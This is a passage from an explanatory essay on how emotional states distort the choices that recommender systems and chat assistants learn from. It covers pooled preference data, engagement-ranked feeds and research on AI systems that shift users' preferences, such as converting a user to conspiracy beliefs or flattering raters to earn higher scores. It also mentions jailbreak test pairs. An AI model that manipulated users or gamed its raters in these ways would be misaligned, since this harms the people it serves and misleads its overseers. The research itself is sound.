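The woman with the two jobs takes the gig one week in ten when she has savings and eight weeks in ten when her rent is due. A motivational mode would have to shift her inclination to gamble by about 2.1 standard deviations to produce that change by itself. A shift of 0.12, the corrected average for romantic cues, would raise how often she takes the gig from 10 percent of weeks to about 12 percent. A machine would need about 3,000 choices in each state to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. At one choice a week, she would take nearly 58 years per state to make that many.

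A real eviction notice is far more frightening than a story about a burglar, so it might change people's choices much more, but the priming experiments give a designer no reason to assume that it does.

Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people, which makes it hard to tell whether a mode switches on and off or varies by degree. When a group's average fear rises by half a point on a seven-point scale, everyone may have become half a point more afraid, or a quarter of them may have become two points more afraid. The rise in disease avoidance that Pick and colleagues recorded during the pandemic was about half as large as the usual spread among people in one country, and it could have happened either way. In the last of Pepper and colleagues' experiments, the more unsafe the world seemed to people after they read the article, the less willing they were to take risks. This fits a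 mode that varies by degree, although anxious people might have given the same answers without reading anything.

To settle the question, researchers would have to follow the same people through many choices before and after a real threat, and see whether each person's choices fall into two clusters or spread out between them. Until then, a continuous measure is safer because it can still represent a switch as a jump between two extremes, whereas a two-mode model has to place a mildly uneasy person in one mode or the other.

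There is little evidence on whether these effects last for days or weeks. Priming experiments last minutes, and Pepper and colleagues excluded online participants who took more than 15 minutes, partly because the effect might have worn off. The war studies mostly cover years. An assistant that books jobs or advises on a lease has to judge whether a fright on Monday still affects a choice on Thursday, and neither kind of study covers that timescale well.

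### What each view can use

The war studies support the view that choices reveal values. Eight years after the violence, survivors in Sierra Leone were no longer in immediate danger but were still more generous to their neighbors. A designer has no record of choices they made in a calmer state to use instead, and it would be odd to dismiss such a lasting concern as panic. The platinum card study also gives the view some support, because customers chose without being rushed and still wanted the status.

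The priming record is a warning for the view that modes are biases, because it shows how easily a designer could give a machine the wrong bias to correct. A designer in 2012 might have programmed an assistant to assume that men lose their loss aversion after a date. Suppose a man comes home from a date and refuses a coin flip that wins 150 or loses 100, because losses still count double for him. The assistant weighs his losses and gains equally (λ = 1), so it can't explain his refusal by loss aversion. It has to conclude that he made a mistake or that he cares less about winning money than he does.

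The failed replications mildly support the view that aims stay fixed while circumstances change, since cues that didn't alter people's circumstances seldom reliably changed their choices. The war survivors' generosity is harder to interpret. If they are generous because they may need their neighbors' help, their aims may be the same as anyone's. But if the war changed whom they care about, their present circumstances won't be enough to predict their choices, and the machine would also need to know what happened to them years ago.

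Lasting changes are a problem for the view that the person's own reflection should decide, because there is no unchanged state in which to ask her. An assistant can ask someone about a taxi ride while she is frightened and again when she is calm, but it can't find out what a war survivor would have thought of her loyalty to her village if there had been no war. She may endorse that loyalty wholeheartedly because of the war.

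## Systems trained on choices from several modes

Few systems that learn from people's choices have information about the chooser's mode. The training data for a chat assistant show which answer a rater picked, and the data for a social media feed show which post a user clicked. Neither shows whether the person was broke, frightened or angry at the time. Training then combines all the choices into one set of scores.

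### What pooling costs

Suppose the woman with the two jobs always takes the one that is better for her, which is the shift when she has savings and the gig when she doesn't. If she has savings 70 percent of the time, her record will show 70 shifts for every 30 gigs, and none of those choices will be a mistake. A machine that fits a single score to each job will score the shift higher and book it every week.

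If her utility is again her pay plus 100 when she can cover the rent, the shift is worth 150 to her with savings and 50 without, and the gig is worth 140 and 80. Three ways of booking her work then have these averages:

- Always the shift: 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 50 = 120
- Always the gig: 0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 80 = 122
- Whichever job suits her savings: 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 80 = 129

The machine ends up with the worst of the three rules. She loses 10 by taking the wrong job in a week when she has savings and 30 in a week when the rent is due, but both kinds of week count equally in the record. More weeks would only increase the machine's confidence in the shift. Switching to the better fixed rule would gain her 2 a week, while including her bank balance in the machine's data would gain her 9.

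### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls a missing fact of this kind hidden context. It includes anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the learned model, such as the chooser's savings, the day of the week or the instructions a rater was following. When a company combines many people's answers anonymously, each rater's identity is also hidden context.

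They prove that standard preference learning handles hidden context by a voting rule called Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison:

BC(a) = the average, over the other options b, of P(a over b)

With unlimited data in which every pair of options comes up equally often, the learned scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts. This is because fitting adjusts the scores until each option's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, apart from the effect of a small penalty on large scores. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the option that wins more often gets the higher score.

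With two options, this is a majority vote among the woman's weeks. With more, the result also depends on which other options are listed. For example, the list might also include two worse gigs, which also pay four times in ten, but only 90 and 80. She ranks the three gigs in order of pay in both kinds of week. The shift comes first when she has savings, but last when the rent is due, because any of the gigs could cover the rent.

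The shift now wins every comparison in the 70 percent of weeks when she has savings and none in the rest, so its Borda count is 0.70. The original gig wins two comparisons out of three when she has savings and all three when she doesn't, so its count is 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3, or about 0.77. The machine would switch to booking the gig every week because of two jobs she would never take while the better gig was available.

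Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, the learned scores rank the options by their average utility. A motivational mode probably doesn't work like that, because it favors some options over others. For example, an empty bank account increases the appeal of the gig much more than the appeal of the shift.

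They also prove that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons alone. If the gig were worth 52 to the woman in rent weeks instead of 80, she would still take it every time, so her record would be the same. But always taking the gig would then average 113.6, and the shift would be the better fixed rule.

One example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on all users' ratings pooled together makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This spares most users a small annoyance, but a few lose information they need to afford college.

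Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A rater in a coalition mode who wants her side's favorite answer to win can mark its closest rival as worse than answers she likes less. This lowers the rival's share of wins, and nobody can tell from the pooled data that she lied.

### Learning a range of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

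P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ converts a gap, measured in units of the combined spread, into a probability. The woman's 70 percent for the shift implies a gap of about 0.52 units. With only two jobs, that could mean a large gap and a large spread or a small gap and a small spread. Comparisons with other jobs help to separate these, because an option with a wide spread sometimes beats very good options and sometimes loses to poor ones.

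They first tried the method on simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 are always worth their number. An option above 0.8 is worth either twice its number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip, so its average value is still its number. Borda count ranks option 0.9 level with option 0.4. Standard preference learning closely followed the Borda counts, while the new method correctly gave the options above 0.8 a wide spread of values.

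Researchers ran a test on language models using a public dataset of paired chatbot answers. Raters had judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and the other half by which was less harmful. Training one model on both halves hides which standard each rater used. The researchers then gave the trained models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into saying something harmful, and counted how often the models scored the harmful answer above the safe one.

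| Scoring method | Training data | Favored the harmful answer | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

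The cautious versions rate an answer by the bottom 1 percent of its score distribution, which penalizes answers that are very good by one standard and very bad by the other. Without this step, both versions favored the harmful answer more often than the standard method did, so learning a distribution did not help by itself.

The method also detected that information was missing from the data. In the version with a mean and a spread, differences between the answers explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 percent for the two combined. The version with a full distribution gave lower figures (63, 53 and 41 percent), so a designer should compare datasets within one version rather than rely on a single figure.

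Caution works well for jailbreaks because the aim is to avoid harmful answers, but it would help the woman less. Even if a machine somehow learned the right distributions, the worst case is 50 for the shift and 80 for the gig, so a cautious machine would always book the gig. She would average 122, which is 7 less than she could get if the machine had her bank balance. The method can alert a designer to a hidden context, but someone still has to identify and record it.

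### What a feed learns from clicks

Social media companies train their ranking systems on huge numbers of quick, often emotional choices. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replying, retweeting and staying for at least two minutes.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what this ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. They recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

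| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with most recent tweets (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | 0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | 0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political out-group or in-group | 0.24 |
| Reader's anger | 0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about own side | 0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | 0.06 |
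| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Internal tests at Twitter had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, so judged by their behavior, users wanted it. But when asked, users said they valued the political tweets it showed them less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

A coalition mode should make people feel warmer toward their own side and colder toward the other, and participants' feelings changed in this way while the ranking selected angrier tweets. The changes were small, though, and people reported them immediately after reading each tweet. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

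Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement ranking. The timeline was drawn from only about 20 tweets, which may have included few civil ones from political opponents.

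A ranking system can promote hostile posts without anyone intending it. Facebook once changed its system to favor reactions and comments, which it regarded as deeper forms of engagement. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about the political out-group attracted especially many of both, particularly "angry" reactions, so the change may have promoted those posts.

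### When longer visits mean less enjoyment

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how a company could make its users worse off even if it cared only about their welfare. They compare the company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

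Their model divides a user into an impulsive system and a forward-looking one. Each post has probability p of hooking the impulsive system, which then moves straight on to the next post. Otherwise the forward-looking system decides whether to leave. Posts are worth v to it on average while it is interested, and it remains interested after each post with probability q. The time each post takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, the average number of posts she reads and the average utility she gets are

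Posts = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when she is glad to be there. The second covers the time when she has had enough but keeps scrolling. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Posts read | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
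| More lasting interest | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The last two rows have the same visit length, but the user gets nothing from one and 10 from the other. A company that measured only visit length couldn't tell them apart. If it kept making posts harder to put down, visits would grow longer until p passed about 0.83, and then the user would suddenly stop opening the app.

Gripping content can be good for people. Kleinberg and colleagues also consider posts that become more valuable as they become more gripping. In this case, welfare first rises with engagement and then falls, so a company needs to know where its content lies on that curve.

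The model treats the forward-looking system's preferences as the person's real ones, which is a normative assumption like the one Bernheim and Rangel made about their cold mode. The model is simpler than their model of addiction because in it, scrolling today doesn't make a user more susceptible tomorrow. Just as the addict's decision to stay at home revealed more about her preferences than her drug use did, a user's decision to delete an app may reveal more than an hour of scrolling.

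### Algorithms trained on quick choices

If quick choices distort what a machine learns, training it on slower ones should reduce the distortion. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by looking at favoritism toward one's own group. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of recommendations by strangers, whose names suggested their race and gender. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the names carried no information about the films. Some participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, and others had 15 minutes and a clock counting in minutes.

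Rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if someone from their own group had recommended it, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. This pattern didn't appear in a second experiment with 753 white men, where the preference was 0.5 points among rushed participants and 0.8 among the rest. Both figures could easily be due to chance.

Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices from each experiment and another on the unhurried ones. In the first experiment, own-group recommendations ranked 2.7 places higher than others after training on rushed choices and about one place higher after training on unhurried ones. In the second, the figures were 3.3 and 1.9 places, even though the choices showed no clear favoritism. An algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes much of the noise, and a small difference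 in how often people click can move an item several places in a ranking.

The researchers also studied two Facebook systems. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people scroll past quickly, and People You May Know suggests new friends, which people say they consider more carefully. In the United States, 662 users rated how much they wanted to see posts in their feeds. Among posts they wanted equally, News Feed ranked those by friends of their own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no favoritism in the friend suggestions for 436 of these users. A study of 200 users in India, with Hindus and Muslims as the groups, had similar results.

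The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how carefully people make the choices behind them, so this comparison is weaker than a randomized one. Still, users' ratings showed little favoritism toward their own group, so it is hard to explain the feed's ranking as an accurate reflection of what they wanted.

Agan and colleagues suggest two corrections. A company could ask a small sample of users what they want to see, learn which kinds of posts people click on more or less than their answers would predict, and adjust everyone's ranking accordingly. It could instead compare quick behavior, such as pausing over a post, with slower behavior, such as writing a comment, and use the difference to estimate what people would choose even more slowly.

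Both corrections assume that careful choices are less biased, which may be true for race and religion but not for politics. In the Twitter study, the tweets people said they wanted were more favorable to their own side. Many people may therefore endorse hostility toward political opponents, at least when they answer survey questions about one tweet at a time.

### When a system can trigger the mode it learns from

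In the earlier examples, a machine failed to record the woman's savings and the film-chooser's hurry. A feed can also change the reader's state by what it shows her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Siththaranjan co-wrote, takes up this harder case. It describes a person by a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The machine's actions can change both the outside world and θ, so a motivational mode is one kind of θ that the machine might trigger.

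In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob values being shown one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's reward as he feels it at each step, then over H steps it gets

−100 + 100 × (H − 1)

by showing him conspiracies every time, and nothing by leaving him alone. Converting him pays as soon as H is 3 or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. Under certain conditions, if a person's average reward after being changed can exceed the best she could get unchanged, a system that plans far enough ahead and maximizes her reward at each moment will always change her.

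Recording the mode solved the woman's pooling problem, but it wouldn't solve this one. Even a system with perfect information about Bob's state needs a rule for deciding whether the natural Bob or the converted Bob should judge its actions. The mathematics doesn't supply that rule. The same numbers could describe an exercise program that Bob dreads at first and later enjoys, and most people would judge that influence quite differently.

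Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Some of these objectives' failures involve Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, because later rewards repay the first loss |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
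| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Prevents later changes of mind, or pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their wants, and still pushes Derek |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if her wants change only as they would have anyway | Often permits only doing nothing |
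| Myopic reward | The person's at the next step only | Still picks clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One the designer chooses | Someone has to choose it, and it can still push Derek |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every one the person could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

Existing systems resemble the first two. A recommender that learns from clicks over time adds up the reward users feel at each moment. A chatbot that learns from ratings gets its score after the rater has read the answer, so flattery or false confidence can raise the score by changing the rater's judgment.

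Making the system look less far ahead doesn't remove the problem. A system that considers only the next click won't convert Bob, because the first step loses 100. But it will choose clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and later makes users distrust the site. A system that looks far enough ahead to account for that distrust can also find the gain from converting people like Bob.

The last objective in the table is the most promising for modes. It allows an action only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as having no system, which resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule for ranking options across conditions. It permits nothing in Bob's case, because the two versions of Bob disagree about everything the system can do. It could still permit the loan that lets the woman take the shift, if she would want that help in both states.

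In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose regulating how AI systems change people's preferences over time, instead of looking for a fixed preference to satisfy. They want these changes to be coherent, based on accurate beliefs and acceptable to the person on reflection, with limits on manipulation. This covers more of the problem than any one reward function, but a designer would still have to specify which changes count as manipulation.

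Mindermann and Armstrong say that a machine manipulates a person if it moves her into situations where she chooses badly by her own reward function. Suppose an app sends the woman a false rent notice when she has savings, and the notice makes her act as though the savings were gone. She takes a gig worth 140 to her over a shift worth 150. The app has manipulated her under this definition, because the choice leaves her 10 worse off by her own reward function.

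The definition is only as good as the machine's model of what she wants. If the notice makes her value a win so much more that she now prefers the gig to the shift, taking the gig is a good choice by her current reward function. A company could then deny that it had manipulated her, and her record of choices would not disprove this. To call the notice manipulative, someone would have to decide that her earlier reward function was the one that counted.

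### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether a feed's ranking changes how people feel about the other party. They ran the experiment on X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. *Science* published it in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

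The researchers gave 1,256 Democrats and Republicans a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of what people ordinarily saw. After three days with no changes, the extension spent a week moving such posts far down some people's feeds and putting extra ones near the top of other people's. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed the same.

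| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The changes in warmth are small and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.035 and 0.036). Piccardi and colleagues compare their size to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The two effects went in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Most participants hadn't noticed any effect on their feeds.

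Anger rose and fell while people were using the site, but the groups reported similar emotions when they looked back on the week. The coolness toward the other party lasted into the next day. A temporary mode could therefore leave behind a slightly changed attitude, though the two surveys asked about emotion differently, so it is uncertain whether the anger faded.

Hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. They also attracted no more engagement than milder political posts. This counts against the simplest explanation, that a feed makes people angry because angry people use it more. Political posts overall attracted more engagement than other posts, so ranking by engagement could still show people more hostility just by showing them more politics.

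A longer experiment appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to see posts either in X's own ranking or in chronological order for seven weeks. People who switched to X's ranking used the site more and moved toward conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched away from it didn't move back.

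The likely reason is that the ranking had led people to follow conservative activists and that, according to the University of St.Gallen, they kept following them after it was switched off. The experiment changed opinions on current issues but not which party people said they supported. Bocconi University contrasts this experiment with a study of the 2020 election, in which turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. If early exposure has lasting effects, turning an algorithm off may be a poor test of the effects it had while on.

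Those follows can mislead a value learner. They look like deliberate choices about whom to listen to, which should be more trustworthy evidence than clicks, but the algorithm had influenced them too. A chronological feed of the accounts a person follows therefore doesn't show what she would have wanted without the algorithm.

### What each view would forbid

Suppose the operator of a feed finds that hostile posts put a reader into a coalition mode, and that she reads more hostile posts once she is in that mode.

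If choices made in a mode reveal values, the operator may not discount her clicks because she was angry. The operator would need another reason to rank hostile posts lower than her clicks would, such as the harm her hostility does to other people. This view still lacks a rule about who may trigger a mode. The follows that outlasted X's ranking suggest that any such rule should cover slow influence as well as sudden provocation.

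Treating the mode as a bias leads to nearly the opposite policy. The operator may not train the feed on a reader's angry clicks as if they showed what she wants, and provoking her to get more of them would be worse. Agan and colleagues' corrections are ways to apply this policy. But the operator still needs independent evidence of a mistake, as Bernheim and Rangel require. Otherwise, a company could suppress a reader's justified anger about a real attack on her rights and call that a correction.

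On the view that her aims stay fixed, the posts' accuracy is what matters. A false report that the other party plans to close her polling station makes her respond to circumstances that don't exist, just as the false rent notice did. A true report gives her information she can use, however frightened it makes her. The operator could still mislead her by showing her only the most alarming true reports, so that she overestimates how common such threats are. It would also be wrong to use her clicks from the week before an election to fill her feed in a quiet month, for the same reason it is wrong to book the woman's jobs from her pooled record.

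If her own reflection is the standard, the operator may not put her into a mode that she would object to entering. It has to ask her both when she is calm and when she is angry, and it may not count approval that the feed produced. That last condition is hard to meet because after seven weeks she may sincerely approve of the accounts that the ranking led her to follow. Her answers from before she joined avoid that influence, but holding her to them forever, as the initial-reward objective does, would prevent her from changing her mind for good reasons. The operator could ask her before the ranking starts, ask again after a few weeks without it, and let her see both answers before she decides. She might still choose a feed full of attacks on the other party, as many of the Twitter users apparently would have, and on this view the operator has no reason to refuse.
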